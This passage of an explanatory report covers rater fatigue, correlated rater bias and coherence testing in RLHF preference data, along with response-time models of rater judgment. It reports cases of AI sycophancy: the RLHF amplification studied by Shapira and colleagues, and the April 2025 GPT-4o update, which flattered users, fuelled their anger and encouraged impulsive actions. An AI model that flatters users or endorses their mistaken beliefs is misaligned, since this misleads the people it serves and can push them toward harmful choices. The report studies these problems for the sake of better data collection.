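Errors on close calls are also the hardest to find afterwards. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when errors fall on pairs that are ambiguous to the reward model, the model is poor at distinguishing a rater's mistake from a pair that really is close.

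### A shift that many raters share

Imagine two raters with different habits when they are tired. One always picks the response on the left, and the other always picks the longer one. If the software puts the responses in random order, the first habit has no lasting effect on the scores beyond adding noise. The second adds a preference for length, and it adds more of it with every comparison. Carelessness can therefore bias a model even though the rater has no opinion to express. (The section "Testing whether a rater's answers are coherent" covers evidence that less consistent raters also give lower harm ratings.)

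Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through what happens when raters' state moves their judgments in one direction. Let p₀ be the probability that raters in their ordinary state prefer response A. Let f be the fraction of judgments that raters make in the altered state, and δ the amount by which that state changes the probability. The average that reaches the reward model is:

(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

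Suppose raters would ordinarily be equally likely to choose a response that comforts the user or one that gives practical advice. If raters make 20% of the judgments in an altered state (f = 0.20), and that state raises the chance of choosing comfort by 15 percentage points (δ = 0.15), the comforting response wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a reward model that fits those choices exactly scores the comforting response log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points, higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values of f and δ for illustration. Nobody has measured either on preference raters, and δ would presumably be near zero on most prompts.

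The 3-point shift occurs even when raters judge independently. A million independent comparisons with the same f and δ would still average 53%, with less uncertainty. Random errors are the special case in which positive and negative values of δ average to zero.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that reward models withstand "systematic shift" in their labels, with accuracy between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 without the shift. But the simulated shifts go up and down equally often, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when everyone's judgments move the same way.

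Standard quality checks would probably miss a shared shift. If two raters each choose the comforting response 50% of the time, they agree on 50% of such pairs. If both are in the altered state and choose it 65% of the time, they agree on 54.5%, so a manager who judged the team by agreement would conclude that its work had slightly improved. Testing the reward model on unseen comparisons doesn't help either, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, if the same affected raters judged them.

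Records of working conditions would make the search far easier. Distinguishing a rate of 53% from 50% takes about 2,900 independent judgments by Lee's formula. If the developer knew which judgments came from the altered state, the difference to detect would be 15 points, and about 120 of those judgments would be enough. A real audit would need more in both cases, because the ordinary rate is unknown and must be estimated from a comparison group.

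### When raters are not independent

Vendors often recruit raters in groups who share a region, a schedule, a manager and a stream of prompts. Their judgments may then resemble one another more than those of raters picked at random. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

In this formula, n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between the judgments of raters in the same group. ρ is zero when group membership makes no difference and one when everyone in a group gives the same answer. Dividing the total number of raters by the design effect gives the number of independent raters who would provide the same information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with one judgment each and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as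 much information as 48 independent raters.

The margin of error on a 50% share is about 3 points either way with 1,000 independent raters, and about 14 points with 48. Ten times as many raters in the same five groups would raise the effective number from 48 to only 50, while adding 1,000 raters in five new groups would double it.

Correlation widens the uncertainty but does not cause or enlarge the 3-point shift. The average is 53% whether ρ is 0 or 0.1, but with ρ = 0.1 any single dataset may land far above or below it. This is a problem for a developer, who trains on one dataset and not on the average of many. If all five groups happened to lean towards comfort during the month of collection, the reward model would learn that lean, even if the next month's data would have leaned the other way.

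No published study gives ρ for preference raters who share working conditions. Lee found negligible correlation between judgments of the same prompt on Chatbot Arena, but its users share no employer or shift. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to nine AI judges from seven model families that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges. This is a reason for caution about replacing a tired team with a panel of models, but it can't be used to estimate ρ among people.

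### How training enlarges a small lean

A 3-point shift sounds harmless, and it might be if the language model simply reproduced it. But training can enlarge it, by an amount that depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. In the ideal case, the probability of each response after training is proportional to:

starting probability × exp(score/λ)

An extra lead of Δr therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(Δr/λ). With λ = 1, the lead of 0.12 multiplies them by 1.13. If the two responses started out equally likely, the model gives the comforting one 53% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose it. With λ = 0.1, the factor is exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3, and the model gives the comforting response 77% of the time. With λ = 0.05, the factor is about 11.

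The same formula also enlarges genuine preferences, which limits the harm. If 80% of raters prefer an accurate answer and the shift lowers this to 77%, a model trained with λ = 0.1 still chooses the accurate answer almost every time. A small shared bias matters most when raters would otherwise be evenly split, as they often are over tone.

These factors describe a perfectly optimised model choosing between two responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the change in a real model depends on its capacity, the training procedure, and how scores vary across all the responses it could give.

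The best evidence that such enlargement happens concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) mathematically traced it from raters' choices to the model's behaviour. Only comparisons between a response that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it can bias the reward towards agreement. They average the log-odds that raters prefer agreement across these pairs. If the average is positive and the Bradley–Terry model fits the data, the reward model scores agreement higher on average.

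Even if raters favor agreement on most pairs, the model may not learn to favor it overall. Four pairs that split 60–40 for agreement together count for less than one that splits 90–10 for correction, because log-odds grow steeply towards the extremes. Clear verdicts from a few attentive raters could therefore outweigh a mild lean among many others, but only on prompts where the attentive raters supply enough of the data to affect the split.

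Shapira and colleagues then prove that light training increases agreement whenever agreeing responses score higher on average. The effect of heavier training is less predictable, because a few responses with extreme scores can reverse it. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, since training has little to amplify if that model almost never endorses a false belief.

They tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then generated new responses from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement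 and reduced it on the others.

Optimisation followed the direction of the tilt, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment began with finished reward models and did not establish which raters' choices had caused the tilt. It also gives no reason to suspect that the raters were distressed. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake, and both reasons could apply to rested raters.

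### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect distressed raters to lean towards emotional validation. This lean differs from sycophancy because a validating response doesn't have to endorse any belief. They make five predictions about it, which require different kinds of data to test.

| Prediction | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| The longer a rater's total exposure to disturbing material, the more the rater prefers unconditional validation. | Companies' records of individual raters |
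| Models show the validating style most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on neutral questions. | Public models |
| Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts and least on neutral ones. | Models with known differences in raters or conditions |
| On distressing prompts, affected models validate more, relative to how often they turn to advice or outside help, than models trained under standard conditions. | Models with known differences in raters or conditions |
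| Where a model could either refuse for safety or offer emotional support, as when a user mentions suicide, affected models lean towards support. | Models with known differences in raters or conditions |

The paper marks only the first prediction as needing proprietary data, but in practice the last three probably depend on companies' cooperation too.

Only the first prediction is about raters. The others are about the finished model, which could have a validating style for many reasons. The company may have wanted a warm product, or the model may have been given a hidden instruction to be warm. Even if validation rose with exposure to disturbing material, the exposure might not be the cause, because raters who have seen more of it may also be getting different tasks.

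Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have designed a pilot study but report no results from it. The study would compare three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, on 200 prompts to check whether their measures of validating style work at all. It couldn't trace the style to distressed people, because an AI model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons used in Tülu's preference training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

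In one well-documented case, people's approval pushed a model in an unwanted direction. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the GPT-4o update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

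The checks before release failed much as expected when raters' judgments shift in the same direction. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. If users' approval favours flattery, a test that counts approval will favour it too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response.

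Shapira and colleagues offer an untested conjecture that would fit this case. They expect sycophancy to be worst when people judge responses to their own prompts, since the person who wrote a prompt is the most likely to share any mistake in it. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, whereas contractors usually judge replies to someone else's.

None of this is evidence about rater state. OpenAI published nothing on whether the users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were tired, rushed or upset, and people also enjoy agreement when they are rested and cheerful. The users also rated single responses rather than comparing them, and OpenAI changed several things at once without reporting the effect of each. To connect the episode with rater state, OpenAI would have to show that the same users approved of flattery more often in some conditions than in others.

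## Testing whether a rater's answers are coherent

A developer can learn whether a rater's condition affects their judgment only by seeing the same person judge the same thing more than once. Coherence tests use these repeated judgments, and they work even on questions of taste or morals. Gold questions and attention checks catch some raters whom coherence tests miss.

### Repeating a comparison

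The simplest test is to give a rater the same comparison again, after enough other work for them to have forgotten their first answer. For example, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to disguise the repetition.

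Three of the six questions had an answer that almost everyone accepted, and people made their own usual choice on these at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions, they did so only 86–88% of the time. People were least consistent on the choices they found difficult. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the inconsistency, because the same people answered the clear questions almost perfectly, and the researchers discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check.

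These figures are higher than the 68% self-agreement among people who judged responses to their own ChatGPT queries, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer on two random occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

Repeated comparisons reveal guessing and indecision but not a habit that a rater applies every time. They would also overstate a rater's consistency if they were short or memorable. Similarly, *Correction as Annotation* (2026) treats the consistency of one person's grammar labels for medieval Latin documents as an upper limit, because stock phrases recur in those documents and repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

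*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), is the fullest study of coherence in preference data. It recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true self-agreement is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%, while a guesser would usually score between 30% and 70%. That is precise enough to catch most guessers but not to rank ordinary raters.

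### Rewording the question and swapping the responses

A developer can test a rater's coherence by asking the same question in different words, such as "Is this response helpful?" and later "Does this response assist the user effectively?" A rater whose answer changes may be reacting to the wording. The test gives false alarms when the new wording changes the meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues warn, for example, against replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", which adds a second requirement.

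The swap test shows a rater the same two responses again in the opposite positions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two AI responses were, and their scores for repeated pairs stayed within one point when the order was reversed. Similarity judgments may be less sensitive to position than preferences are.

If a rater changes their answer when a pair is shown again with the responses swapped, the cause could be either position bias or indecision. To tell which, a developer also has to repeat some pairs in their original order. A rater who always picks the left-hand response will never change their answer when the order stays the same and will always change it when the order is reversed. A rater who is guessing will change their answer about half the time in both cases.

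### Looking for cycles

A rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has produced a cycle. No reward model can reproduce it, because A would have to score higher than itself. Finding cycles requires one person to judge all three pairs separately. A single ranking in InstructGPT's training data could not have contained a cycle, because a ranking puts the responses in order.

A rater who guesses at random on all three pairwise comparisons among three responses produces a cycle only a quarter of the time, so the answers usually look coherent.

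Careful judgment can also produce cyclic preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) describes three responses that differ in rigour, richness and vividness. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C for rigour; B, C, A for richness; and C, A, B for vividness. A rater who picks whichever response is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A every time. The paper's evidence concerns AI judges, so it can't show how often people do this.

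A cycle in pooled data doesn't show that any rater was incoherent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) draws on a paradox known since the eighteenth century. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

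### Gold questions and attention checks

A gold question has a known answer, and an attention check is a gold question so easy that raters should miss it only if they aren't paying attention. For their attention checks, Boerstler and colleagues included patients whose lives a transplant would shorten. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the raters gave the expected score on 46 of 48 known-answer items.

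The 2025 paper on golden questions recommends questions that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary work. These catch raters who aren't reading or have misunderstood the task. Correct answers to them are only weak evidence of how a rater handles close calls. In the kidney study, for example, participants were almost perfect on the clear questions and much less stable on the others.

The table shows how four imaginary raters would do on each test if the software places responses left or right at random and the longer response is correct in half of the gold questions.

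| Rater's habit | Same choice, original order | Same choice, reversed order | Cycles among three responses | Gold questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand response | 100% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Reads carefully and has clear preferences | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 100% |

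Only the gold questions reveal a rater who always picks the longer response, and only if the shorter response is correct on some of them.

### How developers select raters

OpenAI's 2022 screening of raters for InstructGPT worked mainly like a set of gold questions and did not test whether a candidate would give the same answer twice. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model responses, and generally looked for at least 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. They also graded the answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups.

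The screened raters later agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened raters did, so the test did not visibly improve agreement. OpenAI may have cared more about finding people who noticed harmful text.

Developers have published little about how they now choose raters. Accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe selecting people for their expertise or filtering their judgments afterwards. OpenAI recruited graders for GDPval from the professions whose work they would judge, and NVIDIA kept the three closest judgments of each HelpSteer3 item. Filtering of that kind selects for agreement with other raters, so it can keep the judgments of someone who contradicts their own earlier answers but stays near the majority. Academic researchers often rely on a worker's record. Boerstler and colleagues, for example, required workers they recruited through the online marketplace Prolific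 to have at least 50 previous submissions and an approval rate of 98%.

Whether a rater passes a fixed cut-off also depends on the task. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, had six trained annotators pick the best of five summaries in a familiar interface, then rank as many of the best summaries as they liked in a new one. Their average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. A minimum average kappa of 0.5 with colleagues would have excluded one of the six in the old interface and all six in the new one.

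### Answers with no opinion behind them

Long before RLHF, political scientists studied answers that people gave without a settled preference. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. He concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway, and such answers became known as non-attitudes. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that vague questions could produce much of this instability even among people with stable opinions. Vague questions could also make raters' answers inconsistent, since raters often have to decide for themselves what "helpful" means.

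*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. In a well-known experiment, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down.

A constructed preference still contains some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. The developer can't learn anything about the rater's values from a non-attitude.

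### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two public datasets that contain numerical scores, not just comparisons. In PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, people talked with language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), by Li, Mire and colleagues, 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

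Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
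| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and finds 54.9% of them inconsistent. The median of 56.4% is close to that rate, so it probably describes the larger pool. The threshold applies only to the prompts, so a pair can count as inconsistent even when the responses differ. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main table had identical responses. PRISM participants scored several models' replies to the same opening message and were supposed to give better replies higher scores. If the larger pool includes such pairs, 56.4% greatly overstates how often people contradicted themselves.

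The PluriHarms figure counts some expected differences in scores as inconsistencies. Its 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four one prompt was worse and deserved a higher harm score. But the 15-point rule counts a large difference as inconsistent in all seven pairs. By Ghafouri and colleagues' classification, the rater had scored the worse prompt higher, as expected, in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

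The three reworded pairs are a fairer test. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other. The average scores for those two requests were 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group thought the first was worse, and it may have been. The differences are harder to explain that way for a pair about finding weaknesses in software. The averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22% of raters scored the two requests more than 30 points apart.

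### The 44 repeated cases

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the same person had scored identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. They then classified each case by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content.

| Classification | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
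|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no plausible basis for a preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: signs of confusion or of not reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

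Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. That result partly follows from their method, because they had reasoned that such exchanges give people nothing to have a preference about. Another possible explanation is that someone scoring several models' replies side by side might give a plain greeting 100 next to a broken reply and 50 next to a warmer one. They acknowledge that they could not observe what people were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

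The 57% is a share of the 44 cases the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, not of all feedback. They don't report how many exact repeats received matching scores. The categories also don't identify a rater's state, since someone too tired to read properly could produce a case that looks like a non-attitude or a measurement artifact.

### Inconsistent raters and lower harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio, which doesn't require repeated items:

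inconsistency ratio = Var(a, t) / E[Var_random(a, t)]

The ratio's numerator, Var(a, t), is the variance of rater a's scores for prompts on theme t, such as privacy or self-harm. The denominator is the average variance of scores in random samples of the same number of prompts, drawn from everything that rater scored. If a rater's scores on privacy have a variance of 400 and the random samples average 800, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that scores vary as much within the theme as across all the rater's work. Three language models assigned the themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They also required at least five prompts per rater and theme.

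A low ratio doesn't necessarily indicate good judgment, because PluriHarms contains prompts at every level from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives 10 to an innocent question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking will have high variance on that theme, while one who gives 80 to everything about privacy will have zero variance and look perfectly consistent.

The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. If so, inconsistency shifts their scores in the same direction rather than adding random error. But the measure may create part of the correlation, because someone who scores nearly everything on a dangerous theme close to 100 will tend to have both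 a low ratio and a high average.

The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation in the appendix repeatedly drew panels of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of more consistent raters gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of less consistent raters did so for 11. The published figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28, or 18.7%. If so, it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters, which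 flips only 11.3% of labels.

Li and colleagues chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about, aiming to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven harm levels. A small change in average scores will flip more labels there than in a dataset of mostly clear cases. There is also no true harm label to show whether a flip corrected a mistake or introduced one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by coherence would improve a reward model. (The section "Weighting raters by estimated reliability" covers such weights.)

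### What this means for hiring

Personal traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues tested race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and several psychological measures, and none had a clear effect in PluriHarms. After the model accounted for these traits, differences between raters made up about 11% of the remaining variance and differences between themes about half.

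A developer therefore can't expect to find coherent raters by asking applicants about their background or personality. Screening this way could still change the data, because Li and colleagues found that traits predict the harm scores themselves. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These effects explained only about 2% of the variation, but selecting raters by these traits would favour some people's values with little prospect of improving coherence.

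It makes more sense to test applicants directly, preferably on the kind of material they will judge, since coherence varied so much by theme. One test at hiring would show only how someone performed that day. The PluriHarms analysis didn't include sleep, mood or hours worked, so it can't show whether the same person becomes less coherent when tired. Repeating items throughout a rater's shifts could show this.

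### Consistent mistakes and changes of mind

A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" can pass every coherence test while answering a different question from the one the developer intended. Such a rater may even look more coherent than raters who weigh comfort against accuracy each time, because a single rule is easier to apply consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit of coherence tests and suggest comparing how different groups interpret the same item, or interviewing raters about how they understand the instructions.

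Learning can look like incoherence. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify manipulation and other social influence in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, worked through about 175 others over two weeks, then relabelled the original 30 from scratch. The psychologists and communication experts listed 2.28 possible consequences per dialogue the first time and 3.27 the second. The teachers, parents and adolescents hardly changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. Across all groups, people more often described consequences as possible instead of certain the second time.

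The changes in raters' answers look more like growing understanding than carelessness, although longer answers aren't necessarily better and everyone had attended a session after the first round that clarified the instructions. A test that counted every change as an error would have penalised the experts most.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective 250 texts were and later scored them again. The texts included some on which their first scores had been far apart. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own first scores (0.579 and 0.419). The annotators may have moved towards a better reading of the texts or towards the same mistake. A developer who screened on self-agreement would have marked both of them down, even though they agreed with each other far more the second time.

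## Inferring a rater's momentary state from response time and behaviour

Repeated questions take up paid time, and a developer needs many of them to detect a change in one rater. Rating software could instead record how long a rater takes over every comparison, which costs almost nothing and adds no work for anyone. But these times are hard to interpret. A rater who decides in four seconds may have seen an obvious answer or may not have read the responses, and one who decides slowly may be careful, tired or facing a close call.

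### A model of choice and time

Psychologists often analyse response times with the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978). The model describes a person who gathers noisy evidence about two options bit by bit. The noise makes the running total wander, but on average it moves towards the better option. When the total reaches the threshold for either option, the person chooses that option.

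Two numbers control the process. The drift, v, is the strength of the evidence: how fast the total moves, on average, towards the better option. It depends on how far apart the options are for that person and on how well the person is taking them in. The threshold, b, is caution, or how much evidence the person wants before choosing. Together they give the chance of picking the better option and the average time taken:

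P(better option chosen) = σ(2bv)

mean decision time = (b/v) tanh(bv)

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with v as the score gap and 2b as the rationality parameter β. Caution therefore has the same effect on choices as β, and choices alone still let us estimate only the product of v and b.

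The table applies the formulas to three imaginary raters who face the same comparison. The time units are arbitrary.

| Rater | Drift v | Threshold b | Picks the better response | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested and unhurried | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Tired, taking in less | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

The hurried rater and the tired rater leave the same record of choices, so a reward model could not be trained to distinguish them from those choices alone. But the tired rater takes four times as long, and a developer who has both choices and times can recover both v and b. The developer scores each choice as +1 for the better response and −1 for the other, then divides the average score by the average time to get v/b. This is 0.46/0.23, or 2, for the hurried rater and 0.46/0.92, or 0.5, for the tired rater. Since the choices show that bv is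 0.5 in both cases, the hurried rater must have v = 1 and b = 0.5, and the tired rater must have v = 0.5 and b = 1.

This works on averages, but individual times vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than three quarters of the mean in all three rows. If every comparison is equally hard, the usual sample-size formula gives about 14 judgments from each rater for a 90% chance of telling the hurried rater from the rested one by time alone. Telling the tired rater from the rested one takes about 350 judgments from each by time, or about 140 with gold questions of the same difficulty. Haste is therefore much easier to detect than fatigue, and a developer might need several days of work to identify a tired rater from response times.

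Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that, in this model, the time taken and the option chosen are independent once v and b are fixed. If the same rater in the same state judged the same pair many times, the quick judgments would be right as often as the slow ones. Response time indicates the quality of a judgment only because v and b differ between comparisons, raters or hours of the day. A rule that gives more weight to slow judgments, or to quick ones, therefore relies on an assumption about which of the two numbers is changing.

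### What hurry and fatigue do to the two numbers

The table assumes that hurry changes only caution and that fatigue changes only the drift. Experiments support this in part. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010, *Judgment and Decision Making*) gave people more or less time to choose between foods. Time pressure changed both the threshold and how much the drift varied between choices. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014), in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, found that people told to respond quickly also used poorer evidence, so hurry can affect v as well as b.

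The closest evidence on fatigue comes from sleep-deprived people. *Sleep deprivation affects multiple distinct cognitive processes* (Ratcliff and Van Dongen, 2009) analysed a task in which people judged whether a display contained many or few symbols. Sleep loss weakened the evidence people drew from the display, as assumed in the table's third row, but it also affected stages of the response outside the decision itself.

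These choices took a second or two each, whereas a preference rater may read several hundred words. A missed night's sleep also differs from the eighth hour of a shift. A tired rater who wants to go home may also stop being cautious. With v and b both at 0.5, the formulas give 62% correct and a mean time of 0.24, which is nearly the same as the hurried rater's. A developer who looked only at response times would conclude that the rater was rushing and might tell them to slow down, when they needed to stop for the day.

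Reading time is a further problem because the formulas cover only the time spent deciding, so researchers must first subtract the time a person spends taking in the question. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, point out that researchers often treat this delay as constant for pictures, but that with language it may depend on the text. Long responses take longer to read, whatever the rater thinks of them. If a rater skips the second half of a response, the recorded time is shorter, and this looks the same as a faster decision.

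### Training reward models on response times

Most machine-learning researchers who use response times want to measure how strongly a rater prefers one response, which the choice alone doesn't show, rather than detect tired raters. With b = 1, increasing the drift from 2 to 3 raises the better response's chance of winning only from 98.2% to 99.8%, so even hundreds of choices would barely distinguish the two drifts. The mean decision time, however, falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33.

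*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a program that chooses which pair to show a person next and must find their favourite option within a limited total time. As in the example above, the program estimates the strength of each preference by dividing the average choice by the average time. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of choices and response times, then simulated further answers from the fitted models. In these simulations, the program identified the wrong favourite less often when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. The improvement came mainly from strong preferences, and for weak ones response times helped little but did not make the results worse.

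The test simulates participants with the drift-diffusion model, so it shows how useful response times are if that model is correct. Li, Zhang and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's focus varies.

Their method needs a simple formula for preferences and control over which pairs people see. Sawarni and colleagues removed both requirements, so that a developer could train a neural network on comparisons already collected. For each comparison, their method minimises:

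(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

Y is the choice, coded +1 or −1, T is the recorded time, and t is the average time the method predicts for such a pair. The score gap being learned is r, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of it from choices alone. The middle term makes the method less sensitive to small errors in t, because when r₀ is accurate and r equals it, the two parts containing t cancel and leave Y − rT. Sawarni and colleagues prove that with a linear reward, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

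They also tested it with simulated raters on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images, and got lower errors than with choices alone. A scoring program supplied the "true" preferences, and the researchers generated the choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model, with the threshold set to 1 for every rater.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, made weaker assumptions and then tried the method on real raters. They don't convert seconds into strength. They only assume that within a group of similar judgments, usually those of one rater, faster choices reflect stronger preferences. The method sorts each group from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison at the bottom with a score gap of zero. Training then looks for scores that make this order likely. The chance that a comparison q comes next in the order is:

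exp(s_q) / Σ exp(s)

where s_q is the score gap between the winner and the loser in q, and the sum runs over everything not yet placed, including the imaginary comparison. With a single comparison in the group, this becomes exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. A developer can therefore mix comparisons that have times with others that don't.

In simulations where raters differed in their usual speed, the method matched standard training with 61–83% of the data. The test on real data used MultiPref, which includes response times and choices from 227 crowd workers. Ranking by response time performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that time was not a useful sign of preference strength in that dataset. Ranking by how many of the four raters agreed on each comparison worked much better, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over standard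 training. Ranking by the raters' own statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues suspect that the rating form made the response times less useful. MultiPref's workers also marked the strength of each preference, judged several separate qualities and gave reasons, and the recorded times may include all of these tasks. A simpler form might produce more useful times. Even so, the approach failed in this test with real people comparing real language-model responses, although it had succeeded in simulations.

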